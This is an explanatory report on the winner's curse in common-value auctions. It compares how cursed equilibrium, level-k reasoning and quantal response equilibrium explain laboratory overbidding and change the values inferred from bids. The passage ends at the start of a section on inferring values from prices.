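# What Overbidding Reveals About Bidders' Values: Quantal Response, Level-k and Cursed Equilibrium Compared

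## What is the winner's curse, and why does it complicate reading values from bids?

The winner's curse is the tendency to bid too much for an object whose worth is uncertain but the same for every bidder. Each bidder forms an estimate, the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Bidders who overlook this pay more than they should, and often more than the object is worth. This complicates inferring values from bids, because a high bid may come from a high valuation or from this mistake.

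Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, named the curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They argued that oil companies kept earning poor returns on US offshore leases because they bid on their own estimates of a tract's value, which were right on average across all tracts but too high on average for the tracts they won. Kagel (2003) recounts in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that many economists were skeptical because the claim implied that firms repeat an expensive error year after year. A more cynical interpretation was that an oil company that complains about the curse may be trying to get its rivals to bid less.

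### Auction formats and kinds of value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the first-price format, a lower bid saves money if it wins but is less likely to win, so bidders have a reason to bid below what they think the object is worth. In the second-price format, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay.

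Values come in two pure types. In the first, private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and other people's opinions don't change that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that in a second-price auction with private values, bidders do best by bidding exactly their value, whatever the others do, because bidding less risks missing a bargain and bidding more risks winning at a loss. If bidders understand the rules, an analyst can therefore read their values directly from their bids in such an auction.

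With common values, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. The standard example, which also appears in the academy's longer *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), is the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The oil in the ground is the same whoever pumps it. Each company commissions its own geological tests, and the result is its signal, a private clue to the value. A company that saw a competitor's test results would probably revise its own estimate, whereas a diner would have no reason to. Most real auctions mix private and common values. For example, someone bidding for a painting may want both to look at it and to resell it.

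### Why winning is bad news

Suppose four companies have equally good tests for oil. Before the auction, each company's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If all four bid more when their estimates are higher, the winner learns that the other three estimates were lower, which is evidence that there is less oil than its own test suggested. A sensible bidder allows for this in advance, since the bid only matters if it wins.

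Two quantities make this precise, and they recur throughout the literature. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, following earlier work by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, write V for the object's value, X for a bidder's own signal and Y for the highest signal among the rivals. Then:

- r(x) = E[V | X = x] is the unadjusted value: what the object is worth on average given one's own signal x and nothing else.
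- v(x,y) = E[V | X = x, Y = y] is the expected value given one's own signal and the highest rival signal. Setting y equal to x gives v(x,x), the value conditional on just winning, where the strongest rival has the same signal.

In equilibrium every bidder makes the best possible bid given correct beliefs about how the others' bids depend on their signals. (The full name is Bayesian Nash equilibrium.) When bidders are alike and care only about expected money, the equilibrium bid in a second-price auction is

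b(x) = v(x,x).

The rule is to bid v(x,x), what the object would be worth if the strongest rival's signal equaled your own signal x. If your rivals follow this rule, the strongest of them, with signal y, bids v(y,y). Raising your bid above v(x,x) wins you extra auctions only when y is above x, and you then pay v(y,y) for something worth less, v(x,y). Lowering your bid loses you auctions where y is below x, which you would have won for less than the object is worth.

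With common values, a bidder's best bid depends on how rivals bid, because their bidding determines how much winning should lower her estimate of the item's value. Her bid therefore depends on her beliefs about rivals even in a second-price auction, where Vickrey's rule for private values, bidding one's own value, is best whatever the others do.

Usually r(x) is larger than v(x,x), so bidders who ignore what winning implies about the object's value overbid. One exception is when the object is worth the sum of two bidders' signals. A bidder with a high signal who learns that the rival's signal is equally high should then raise their estimate of the value, so ignoring this information leads to underbidding.

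### The Kagel–Levin design

Economists could not settle from field data on oil leases whether the curse was real, so they tested it in the laboratory. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) used a design that became standard. The experimenter draws the object's value S from a wide range in which every value is equally likely. Each of N bidders then receives a signal drawn uniformly from the interval between S − a/2 and S + a/2. Bidders know a, which measures how unreliable the signals are, but not S.

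Away from the ends of the range, the signal is an unbiased estimate, so r(x) = x. The value conditional on just winning is

v(x,x) = x − a(N−2)/(2N).

The deduction comes from the N − 2 bidders who are neither you nor your strongest rival. For a given S, each of them has a signal below x with probability u = (x − S)/a + 1/2, so all of them do with probability u^(N − 2). Every u between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Weighting each u by u^(N − 2) gives an average u of (N − 1)/N, and converting from u back to S gives the formula.

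Suppose a = $60 and a bidder's signal is $100. With two bidders, she deducts nothing from her signal, because a single rival with the same signal gives her no reason to lower her estimate. With four bidders, the object is worth $85 on average when she ties for the highest signal, and with seven it is worth about $78.57. As N grows, this average approaches $70, the lowest value consistent with her signal. Bidders in a second-price auction should therefore bid more cautiously when they face more rivals.

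In the first-price version, bidders also have an incentive to shade their bids. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001), an earlier draft of Kagel's survey, shows that the equilibrium bid is very close to x − a/2, the lowest possible value of the object. With four bidders, the bidder with the highest signal needs 60 percent of the a/2 deduction just to break even on average. With seven bidders, it is 75 percent. The rest is the winner's profit. The break-even bid is a little below v(x,x) because it assumes that all the rivals' signals are lower, with none tied.

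### What laboratory bidders did

A simple classroom auction can produce the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) recommended auctioning a jar of coins to a class, predicting that the average bid would very likely be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. When Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran similar auctions with MBA students in 1983, the jars were worth $8.00, the average estimate was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners lost about $2 on average, even though the students as a group underestimated the jars' value. But the students got no feedback between auctions, and a few extreme bids had a large effect on the average winning bid.

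Kagel, Levin and their colleagues gave people many more chances to learn. Bidders started with a cash balance, gained or lost real money, and after each round saw every bid, every signal and the true value. Anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop. The table shows first-price results from Kagel's survey. The spread of signals differed between experiments, so each profit is best compared with its own prediction.

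| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, groups of 4 (a = $36) | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, groups of 7 (a = $36) | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The winner made a profit in only 17 percent of the auctions with inexperienced bidders. In these auctions, 59 percent of all bids were above the break-even point, and about 40 percent of the bidders went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry made errors similar to the students' in a version where the lowest offer won the contract.

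The winner's curse got worse with more rivals. The equilibrium bid in these first-price auctions barely depends on N, yet people bid higher in larger groups. Perhaps they were responding to competition as they would in a private-value auction, where it makes sense to bid higher against more rivals. That would not justify ignoring N in a second-price auction, where the equilibrium bid v(x,x) clearly falls as N rises. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995) found in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior* that bidders still failed to lower their bids, and Kagel's survey describes the bids as not changing. I think this result is the most damaging to the idea that bidders are careful, since someone who understood why winning is bad news would at least know to bid lower.

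The effect of giving bidders more information was another sign of the curse. In equilibrium, announcing the lowest signal should raise the price by an average of $1.78 in the groups of six or seven. Instead, it lowered the price by $1.79, probably because the most overoptimistic bidders revised their estimates down.

Experience helped bidders, but less than the table suggests. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, attribute the later profits both to experience and to the bankruptcy of the worst overbidders. The same bidders who made money in groups of three or four lost money in groups of six or seven. Even the very experienced bidders earned only half the predicted profit in groups of four and about a fifth in groups of seven.

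### Two meanings of the term

Whether those veterans suffered from the winner's curse depends on the definition. Crawford and Iriberri count any tendency to bid above equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, reserve the term for bidders who can expect to lose money when they win. The groups of three or four, who earned $4.32 where equilibrium predicted $7.48, were cursed in the first sense but not in the second. The groups of six or seven were cursed in both. (Kagel complains of a third usage, common among theorists, in which the curse is the gap between the two value estimates, a gap that even a perfectly rational bidder faces.)

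The looser definition is more useful for reading values from bids, because an analyst who assumes equilibrium will misread any bid that departs from it, whether or not the bidder loses money.

### From bids back to values

A bid depends at least on the bidder's information, beliefs about the other bidders, payoff from each outcome, and errors. The analyst sees only the bid, and a high bid might reflect an encouraging signal, a wrong belief about how rivals bid, a taste for winning, or a mistake.

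The cause of overbidding was disputed even in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the values and signals. Robert Hansen and John Lott argued in 1991 that overbidding might be rational, because a bidder with almost nothing left in the account keeps any gains but can't be made to pay large losses. If so, the bidders understood the auction and the experimenters had the payoffs wrong. Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse*, tested the idea by running other, profitable auctions alongside the common-value ones and having subjects agree to work off any remaining debt at $10 an hour. With seven bidders and a = $60, winners still lost an average of $1.67 per auction in one experiment and $3.60 in another, where equilibrium predicted gains of $11.13 and $8.85. The losses were concentrated in the first ten rounds. These results make limited liability a poor explanation of the curse,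 but the original bids alone could not have shown that.

Outside the laboratory, the analyst usually can't run the extra experiment. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau found in 1987 that early offshore leases lost money on average when seven or more companies bid. These losses look like the winner's curse, but most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so companies might have allowed correctly for the competition they expected and then met more. Kagel reports that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred this second explanation, in which companies misjudged how many rivals would bid but understood what winning means.

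So the analyst has to assume some of the four ingredients to recover the rest. Analysts usually assume equilibrium, which fixes beliefs, and then solve for values. Eyster and Rabin note that most empirical research estimating bidders' valuations explicitly assumes that bidders do not succumb to the curse. If they do, the estimates are biased in a predictable direction. In the second-price Kagel–Levin auction, an analyst who assumes equilibrium adds a(N−2)/(2N) back to each bid to recover the signal behind it. A bidder who bid x never made that deduction, so the analyst will overestimate their signal.

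## How do cursed equilibrium, level-k and quantal response each produce overbidding?

In each of these models, a bidder may bid near r(x), the unadjusted value, instead of the equilibrium bid, v(x,x). A cursed bidder knows how high her rivals tend to bid but overlooks what their bids reveal. A level-k bidder has oversimplified beliefs about her rivals. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a bidder has accurate beliefs about her rivals but makes mistakes in choosing her bid. The sale of a single used car illustrates these differences.

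### Cursed equilibrium

In an example from Eyster and Rabin, a seller can sell his car for a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is. Both announce at the same time whether they want to trade, and the sale goes ahead if both say yes. The seller gains only by selling a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses.

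Now suppose the buyer knows that sellers say yes half the time but doesn't connect this with the quality of the car. She thinks a car she gets to buy has an even chance of being a peach, which makes it worth $1,500 on average, so she says yes. Eyster and Rabin also allow this mistake to be partial. The buyer puts weight χ on the seller saying yes half the time whatever the car's quality, and weight 1 − χ on the truth. She then thinks a car she gets to buy is a peach with probability χ/2 and values it at $1,500χ. If χ is above 2/3, she buys and always gets a lemon.

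The general definition works the same way. In a χ-cursed equilibrium every player makes the best choice given her beliefs, and she believes that others with private information t will take action a with probability

χ · (average probability of a) + (1 − χ) · (true probability of a given t).

The average covers everything the others might know, given what she knows. If you average the whole expression over t, you get the average probability back, so a cursed player is always right about how often others take each action. Her error concerns the link between what they do and what they know. At χ = 0 the model reduces to ordinary equilibrium. At χ = 1, players are fully cursed and ignore the link completely. Kagel and Levin had already modeled such bidders, and Eyster and Rabin added the cases in between. In Eyster and Rabin's account, the buyer fails to think about how the seller uses his information,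 but she doesn't take him for a fool.

To get from this definition to a bid, they show that a cursed player acts as if her payoff were a weighted average. With weight 1 − χ the object is worth what it is really worth, and with weight χ it is worth r(x), whatever her rivals know. A cursed equilibrium is therefore an ordinary equilibrium of a game with these altered payoffs, and the earlier argument for bidding v(x,x) in a second-price auction carries over. The cursed bid is

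b(x) = (1 − χ)v(x,x) + χr(x).

In the Kagel–Levin design this comes to x − (1 − χ)a(N − 2)/(2N). In the earlier example, with a signal of $100 and a = $60, a half-cursed bidder facing three rivals bids $92.50, while the equilibrium bid is $85. A fully cursed bidder bids $100 however many rivals she has. Kagel, Levin and Harstad observed this same failure to bid lower in larger groups.

In the first-price version, a fully cursed bidder bids about x − a/N, which is $85 with four bidders and $91.43 with seven, while the equilibrium bid is about $70 in both cases. She treats the auction as a private-value auction, which would explain why laboratory bidders bid higher in larger groups.

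The model also explains why winners might profit in small groups and lose money in large ones without any change in how they think. In the second-price Kagel–Levin auction, a fully cursed winner pays the second-highest signal, which exceeds the object's value by a(N − 3)/(2(N + 1)) on average. Partly cursed bidders take something off. Setting one amount against the other, winners lose money on average only if

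χ > 2(N − 1)/((N + 1)(N − 2)).

The threshold is 1 with three bidders, 0.6 with four and 0.3 with seven. In the first-price version it is 0.8 with four bidders and 0.35 with seven. If everyone had a χ of 0.5, groups of four would make money and groups of seven would lose it, much as the moderately experienced bidders did. Eyster and Rabin prove more general results for second-price auctions. When signals are symmetric, cursedness alone can't produce average losses with fewer than four bidders. Under mild conditions, any χ above zero produces average losses once there are enough bidders.

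Cursedness does not always push bids up. If two bidders compete for an object worth the lower of their two signals, v(x,x) is x and r(x) is less than x, so cursed bidders bid too little. A design by Christopher Avery and John Kagel has both effects at once. Two bidders get independent signals between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum. The equilibrium bid is 2x, and the cursed bid is (2 − χ)x + 2.5χ. A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 1 bids 3.5 instead of 2, because she credits her rival with an average signal. With a signal of 4 she bids 6.5 instead of 8, for the same reason. (A sentence in Eyster and Rabin's paper has high and low signals the wrong way round, as Crawford and Iriberri point out.)

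With private values, cursedness has no effect on bids. Both v(x,x) and r(x) equal x, so the formula gives a bid of x for every χ. Cursedness also has no effect in first-price auctions with private values or, more generally, in any game where a player could learn nothing about her own payoff from what the others know. A private-value bidder only needs to know how often her rivals make each bid, and a cursed bidder gets that right. Cursedness therefore can't explain any overbidding in private-value auctions.

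### Level-k

A level-1 buyer of the used car assumes that the seller decides by tossing a coin, so she expects the car to be worth $1,500 on average and buys it. A level-2 buyer assumes that the seller is at level 1. A level-1 seller offers lemons and keeps peaches, however naive his view of the buyer, so the level-2 buyer correctly refuses.

In auctions an extra step makes less difference to how well people do, and everything depends on where the reasoning starts. Crawford and Iriberri consider two versions of level 0:

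- A random level 0 picks any bid in the feasible range with equal probability, whatever her signal.
- A truthful level 0 bids r(x), what her own signal suggests.

Level 0 mainly describes how other bidders assume their rivals bid, since few real people seem to behave that way. A "random level 1" bidder believes her rivals bid at random, and a "truthful level 1" bidder believes they bid r(x). Neither type bids randomly or truthfully herself, except by coincidence.

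Consider random level 1 in a second-price auction. If her rivals' bids have nothing to do with their signals, beating them tells her nothing about the object, which is worth r(x) on average whether she wins or not. If z is the highest rival bid and f(z) its probability density, her expected profit from bidding b is the sum of (r(x) − z)f(z) over all z below b. Raising b adds profitable wins as long as z is below r(x) and unprofitable ones after that. She therefore bids

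b(x) = r(x),

exactly the bid of a fully cursed bidder.

The cursed bidder is right about how often her rivals make each bid, while the random level-1 bidder wrongly thinks that every bid is equally likely. But f(z) drops out of the answer because, in a second-price auction, a bidder who sees no information in her rivals' bids doesn't need their distribution to choose her own. An error about that distribution doesn't change her bid, so bids from these auctions alone can't show whether she is cursed or random level 1.

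In a first-price auction, the distribution of level 0's bids affects how far a level 1 bidder should shade her bid, so the match between random level 1 and fully cursed bidding is less secure. *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) shows that random level 1 bids x − a/N in the Kagel–Levin design, which is again very close to the fully cursed bid. This result assumes that level 0's bids run from x − a to x + a. If they ran only from x − a/2 to x + a/2, the range of possible values given the signal, the same calculation would give x − a/(2N), which is half as much shading.

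Random level 2 believes that her rivals are at level 1 and bid r(x). Their bids now rise with their signals, so she does see that winning is informative. Like an equilibrium bidder, she bids what the object is worth if she only just wins. But she has a different idea of whom she would just beat. In equilibrium, the rival she ties with has the same signal as she does. If rivals bid their full signals, a rival who ties with a bid of b has a signal of b, so her own bid must solve

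b = v(x,b).

When the strongest rival's signal y is a little below x, v(x,y) in the Kagel–Levin design is v(x,x) − (x − y)/N. Putting b in place of y and solving gives

b(x) = x − a(N − 2)/(2(N − 1)).

With a signal of $100 and four bidders, this bidder bids $80, compared with $85 in equilibrium. She expects rivals to overbid, so if $80 is enough to beat them, their signals must be $80 or lower. That is worse news about the item's value than a tie at a signal of $100. The more she expects rivals to overbid, the more she fears the winner's curse and the less she bids.

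A truthful level-1 bidder has the same belief, because truthful level 0 also bids r(x), so she makes the same low bid. A truthful level-2 bidder expects these low bids, concludes that winning is not such bad news about the item's value, and bids above her own signal. The table gives second-price bids for a signal of $100 and a = $60.

| Bidder | Four bidders | Seven bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $85.00 | $78.57 |
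| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | $92.50 | $89.29 |
| Fully cursed, or random level 1 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Random level 2, or truthful level 1 | $80.00 | $75.00 |
| Truthful level 2 | about $116 | about $123 |

So the model predicts overbidding if most bidders are at level 1 and think their rivals bid at random, but level-1 bidders who think their rivals bid truthfully would bid too little. Crawford and Iriberri call the choice of level 0 the key to the model's explanatory power. They allow for both types because they find it implausible to rule out the truthful version in advance, and they estimate how common each is from the data.

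The level-2 prediction is much stranger in Avery and Kagel's auction. A bidder at random level 1 bids her signal plus 2.5. A level-2 bidder with signal x who beats such a rival with signal y gets an object worth x + y and pays y + 2.5, so she gains x − 2.5 whatever the rival's signal is. If her own signal is above 2.5, she always wants to win, and Crawford and Iriberri assign her a bid of 6.5, the highest she expects from her rival. If it is below 2.5, she never wants to win, and they assign her a bid of 3.5, the lowest she expects. Her bid therefore jumps from 3.5 to 6.5 as her signal passes 2.5, which cursed equilibrium does not predict at any degree of cursedness.

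In second-price auctions with private values, level-k thinking produces no mistakes from level 1 upward, since all these types bid their value x. In first-price auctions, they all bid as in equilibrium if values are uniformly distributed, as they are in most experiments. With other distributions they can bid above or below equilibrium, so level-k, unlike cursed equilibrium, might explain overbidding with private values.

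### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Players in their model choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they know that others do the same. In the most common version, the logit, a bidder with signal x makes bid b with probability

Pr(b|x) = exp(λU(b|x)) / Σ exp(λU(a|x)).

Here U(b|x) is her expected payoff from bidding b, and the sum runs over every bid a that she could make. The precision λ measures how strongly she responds to payoffs. If λ is zero, she bids at random. As λ grows, she becomes almost certain to make her best bid. When one bid is worth a dollar more than another, she is exp(λ) times as likely to choose it, or about 1.2 times if λ is 0.2 and 7.4 times if λ is 2.

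U depends on how her rivals bid, but they are noisy too, and their choices depend on how noisily she bids. QRE requires everyone's beliefs about these noisy choices to be correct, so the probabilities that go into U must equal the probabilities that come out of the formula. A set of probabilities that meets this condition is a fixed point. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that one way to look for it is to assume at first that everyone chooses at random, work out the noisy responses to that, then the noisy responses to those responses, and so on until the probabilities stop changing. This often leads to a QRE, though not in every game.

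The fixed point in the used-car example is easy to compute. The seller chooses correctly when he offers a lemon or keeps a peach. In the table, λ is per $1,000 of payoff, and the last column gives the buyer's average gain on each car she buys.

| λ | Seller chooses correctly | Buyer says yes | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $500 |
| 1 | 63% | 52% | $122 |
| 2 | 72% | 46% | −$149 |
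| 5 | 80% | 27% | −$391 |

At λ = 1 the seller makes mistakes so often that more than a third of the cars sold are peaches, so buying is the right choice. At λ = 2 the buyer loses only a little money by buying, so she still says yes almost half the time. By λ = 5 the loss is larger and she usually refuses.

Buying pays if the seller errs more than a third of the time, because the chance of getting a peach is then above a third. A cursed buyer believes she has that chance when χ passes 2/3. She imagines a seller whose decisions depend only loosely on what he knows, while the buyer in a QRE actually faces one. In both models the seller agrees to sell half the time overall, so the share of peaches among the cars sold can distinguish them, but the number of cars on offer can't.

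The same forces operate in auctions. In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) study a second-price auction in which two bidders get whole-number signals from 0 to 10 and the object is worth the higher of the two. In this auction v(x,x) equals x, and in the symmetric equilibrium both bidders bid their own signals.

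If your rival bids her signal, overbidding costs you nothing, because when you win, you pay her signal and the object is worth at least that much. With a signal of 5, you can expect to make about $1.36 by bidding $5, and the same by bidding a million dollars. Underbidding costs you money because you miss bargains. A bid of $2.50 earns about $1.09 on average, and a bid of zero about 23 cents. So bidders who make cheap errors more often than expensive ones will mostly err by bidding too high.

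Bidding errors in private-value auctions also tend toward overbidding. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, compared two treatments and found overbidding in both, but more in the one where overbidding cost less. The direction of the errors thus depends on the payoffs, and the same kind of noise could produce underbidding in an auction with different payoffs.

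Noise also changes what a careful bidder should do. Suppose your rival in the maximum-value auction bids completely at random. You then learn nothing about her signal by beating her, so there is no winner's curse to allow for, and your best bid is r(x). This is $5 if your signal is 0, about $6.36 if it is 5, and $10 if it is 10. For every signal below 10, it is above the equilibrium bid. Real rivals are less noisy than that, but any noise weakens the link between their bids and their signals. Camerer and colleagues conclude that QRE always contains some partly cursed behavior, which in their model is a reasonable response to the rivals a bidder actually has.

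A bid above v(x,x) may therefore be a slip or a correct response to other bidders' slips. Overbidding by some bidders also limits overbidding by others. Once rivals overbid, winning with a high bid can mean paying more than the object is worth, so overbidding is no longer harmless. Bidding too low also sacrifices less expected profit, because the bidder would rarely have won anyway.

Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok object that QRE can explain too much. Players in QRE behave as if a random error were added to each option's payoff. Their paper *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) proves that without further restrictions on these errors, the model fits any behavior in any game. For example, suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. If the worse option's error is usually +2 but occasionally negative enough to bring its average to zero, players will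 usually choose the worse option.

Goeree and colleagues reply that almost everyone who applies QRE assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every option, which rules out such tricks. The logit formula includes this assumption, so a bid with a higher expected payoff is always more likely to be chosen. The reply seems right for the logit model, but it makes the logit assumption part of the explanation. An analyst who uses QRE to infer values from bids also relies on that assumption.

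### What the models keep from equilibrium

Each model gives up a different part of what equilibrium assumes about bidders.

| | Right about how often rivals make each bid | Right about how bids depend on signals | Always makes the best bid given her beliefs | Same rule for every bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursed equilibrium | Yes | No, if χ > 0 | Yes | Yes, in the basic version |
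| Level-k | No | No | Yes | No |
| QRE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in the basic version |

Level-k allows for differences between bidders by assigning each one to one of several types. The basic versions of cursed equilibrium and quantal response use a single χ or λ for everyone. Eyster and Rabin also define a version in which χ varies from person to person, and they use it in much of their data analysis. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let λ vary in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, so some players respond more sharply to payoffs than others, and everyone knows the distribution of these differences.

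In 2005, Eyster and Rabin thought QRE was poorly suited to the errors they were interested in, though they saw it as a complement to cursedness. Two years later, Crawford and Iriberri knew of nobody who had applied QRE to common-value auctions. The work on maximum-value auctions weakens Eyster and Rabin's doubt about QRE, at least for a game in which overbidding costs bidders so little. It is harder to see how noise alone would make bidders in the sum-of-signals auction bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones, unless the noise is strong enough to hide most of what their rivals know.

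### First attempts or settled play

The models also apply to different stages of a bidder's experience. Crawford and Iriberri designed their level-k model for people facing an unfamiliar auction. Equilibrium beliefs are plausible, they argue, when bidders have had many chances to learn from similar auctions. Without that experience, bidders have to reason about what others will do, and few people do this by solving for a fixed point. Level-k reasoning has a definite starting point and stops after a step or two. There is also evidence for the model from experiments on quite different games, in which most people seemed to be at level 1 or level 2. When Crawford and Iriberri fit it to auctions, they use only the first five rounds played by inexperienced bidders.

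Cursed equilibrium and QRE both assume that people know how others behave. For full cursedness, Eyster and Rabin suggest how people could learn this. Suppose each new generation of bidders can look up past bids, but not what earlier bidders knew or what the objects turned out to be worth. If they don't think about why people bid as they do, they will learn the distribution of bids but not its link to signals.

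That explanation fits some markets better than the laboratory. Kagel and Levin's bidders saw every signal and the true value after each round, so the supposedly missing information was available to them. Crawford and Iriberri suggest that they may still have overlooked it because they concentrated on the winner's own signal, bid and profit. The explanation also works best when bidders' signals are independent. In the Kagel–Levin design they are correlated, so a newcomer would have to learn separately how rivals bid when her own signal is high and when it is low.

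Partial cursedness is harder to justify. Crawford and Iriberri see no obvious reason why someone who has noticed that bids depend on signals would take only part of that link into account. Eyster and Rabin also doubt that learning could justify their exact formula, and say they propose it mainly for practical reasons. It adds one parameter to equilibrium and applies to any game in which people's private information doesn't affect their available actions, and the same χ might explain a person's behavior in many settings.

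Eyster and Rabin also acknowledge that one prediction of cursed equilibrium seems somewhat unlikely. Suppose a buyer makes an offer for a company whose value only the owner knows, and the company is always worth less to the buyer than to the owner. Both know that no trade can benefit them both, yet a cursed buyer still makes a positive offer.

QRE has its roots in psychology experiments in which people compared the brightness of two lights or the loudness of two sounds, and answered more randomly when the difference was small. In the logit formula, choices are likewise more random when the difference in expected payoffs is small. Economists more often attribute the randomness to each person's private reasons, which the analyst can't observe. On that view an odd bid may not be a mistake, which matters a good deal when inferring what bidders want.

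In new situations, people question QRE's requirement of correct beliefs more than any other part of the model. Goeree and colleagues quote an experimentalist who told them, "I like the QR but not the E." They accept the point and recommend level-k reasoning for games people play only once.

In one pricing example, level-k fits behavior in the first round, while QRE fits behavior in later rounds. Two sellers each choose a price between 60 and 160, and the one with the lower price sells more. In the more competitive version, the Nash equilibrium price is 60, while level-k predicts prices between 88 and 90 for levels 1 to 3. The average price was 88 in the first round and fell to about 80 over the following rounds, close to the QRE prediction of 78, which used a λ estimated from a different game.

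Bidders in laboratory common-value auctions get plenty of feedback but learn slowly, so a model of how people play a game for the first time may describe their bids for longer than it would in a simpler game.

### Adding noise to the belief models

Real bids vary, and even a one-cent deviation contradicts a model that predicts one exact bid for each signal. To compare cursed equilibrium or level-k with data, an analyst therefore needs a model of errors, and can use the logit formula. In general, the analyst keeps the formula but replaces U with the payoff that a mistaken bidder expects.

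For cursed equilibrium, the perceived payoff is

Uχ(b|x) = (1 − χ)U(b|x) + χUc(b|x).

U is the correct expected payoff. Uc is the payoff a fully cursed bidder expects, her chance of winning with b times the difference between r(x) and the average price she would pay. χ governs what bidders overlook, and λ governs how reliably they act on their beliefs. The model is plain QRE when χ = 0 and approaches ordinary cursed equilibrium as λ becomes very large.

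For level-k, each level has its own perceived payoff Uk, based on what it believes about its rivals. If a share f(k) of bidders is at level k, the probability of seeing bid b after signal x is

Pr(b|x) = Σk f(k) · exp(λUk(b|x)) / Σa exp(λUk(a|x)).

Crawford and Iriberri freely estimate the share of bidders at each level. Camerer and colleagues assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level determines all the shares. Either method can give each bidder her own λ.

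The two teams also differ on whether bidders expect their rivals to make errors. Crawford and Iriberri's level-2 bidder makes errors herself but thinks that her level-1 rivals make none, while the level-2 bidder in Camerer and colleagues' model knows that her rivals are noisy. An analyst can likewise model cursed bidders as responding either to an error-free cursed equilibrium or to the scattered bids that people really make. Bidders who expect noise have good reason to treat winning as weaker evidence that the item is worth less than they estimated, and so to bid higher. But if the analyst only adds errors around an exact prediction, bidders have no such reason, and the estimated χ or levels have to account for overbidding that noise might otherwise explain.

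Adding noise to level-k also makes it more like QRE. A random level-1 bidder acts as if her rivals had λ = 0. A noisy level-2 bidder responds to noisy level-1 rivals, a noisy level-3 bidder responds to noisy level-2 rivals, and so on. Repeating these noisy responses often leads to QRE. Rogers and colleagues start from QRE instead and develop a version in which players underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. One special case of their model is the cognitive hierarchy model, a close relative of level-k in which each player thinks her rivals are a mixture of all the levels below her own.

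## What values does each model infer from the same bid?

Economists usually infer values from bids by assuming equilibrium and working backward. *Mechanism Redesign* (2017) describes how the analyst observes the distribution of bids, treats each bid as a best response to it, and inverts the best-response function to recover the bidder's value. With common values, the analyst must first recover the bidder's signal and then infer from it what the object is worth. Cursed equilibrium, level-k and QRE each relate signals to bids differently, so the same bid implies a different signal under each model.

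The running example is a second-price Kagel–Levin auction with four bidders and a = $24, so every signal is within $12 of the object's value. The worked figures were calculated for this report from Crawford and Iriberri's published bid formulas for the design.

### From a bid to a signal

Suppose a bidder bids $100. In equilibrium, bidders in this auction bid a(N − 2)/(2N) = $6 below their signals, so her signal was $106. If she is half-cursed, she bids only $3 below her signal, so it was $103. If she is fully cursed or at random level 1, she bids her signal, so it was $100. If she is at random level 2, she bids a(N − 2)/(2(N − 1)) = $8 below her signal, so it was $108. If she is at truthful level 2, she expects her rivals to bid too low and bids about $6.45 above her signal, so it was about $93.55.

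Each of these bidders thinks the object is worth $100 on average in the situation she has in mind when she bids. The equilibrium bidder imagines tying with a rival whose signal is also $106, and v(106,106) is $100. The random level-2 bidder imagines tying with a rival who has a signal of $100 and bids all of it, and v(108,100) is also $100. The fully cursed bidder doesn't think about her rivals' signals, and r(100) is $100. A bid in a second-price auction therefore reveals what the bidder thinks the object is worth in some situation, but the analyst needs a model to identify that situation.

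For cursed equilibrium, the problem comes down to one equation with two unknowns:

b = x − 6(1 − χ).

Someone who has only the bid can't solve for x without being sure of χ, or for χ without knowing x, as an experimenter might.

More bids of the same kind don't help much to tell the rules apart. Every rule in this example raises the bid by a dollar when the signal rises by a dollar, so the spread of bids is the same under all of them. The highest and lowest of four bids are $14.40 apart on average whether the bidders are rational or fully cursed. An analyst could estimate a from that gap. But four rational bidders with signals around $106 and four fully cursed bidders with signals around $100 produce the same bids, as long as the signals aren't close to the ends of the range.

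### From prices to values

Most people who study auctions care more about what the object was worth and whether the winner overpaid than about one bidder's signal. To infer both from prices, suppose for now that all four bidders follow the same rule. The bidder with the second-highest signal then makes the second-highest bid, which is the price.

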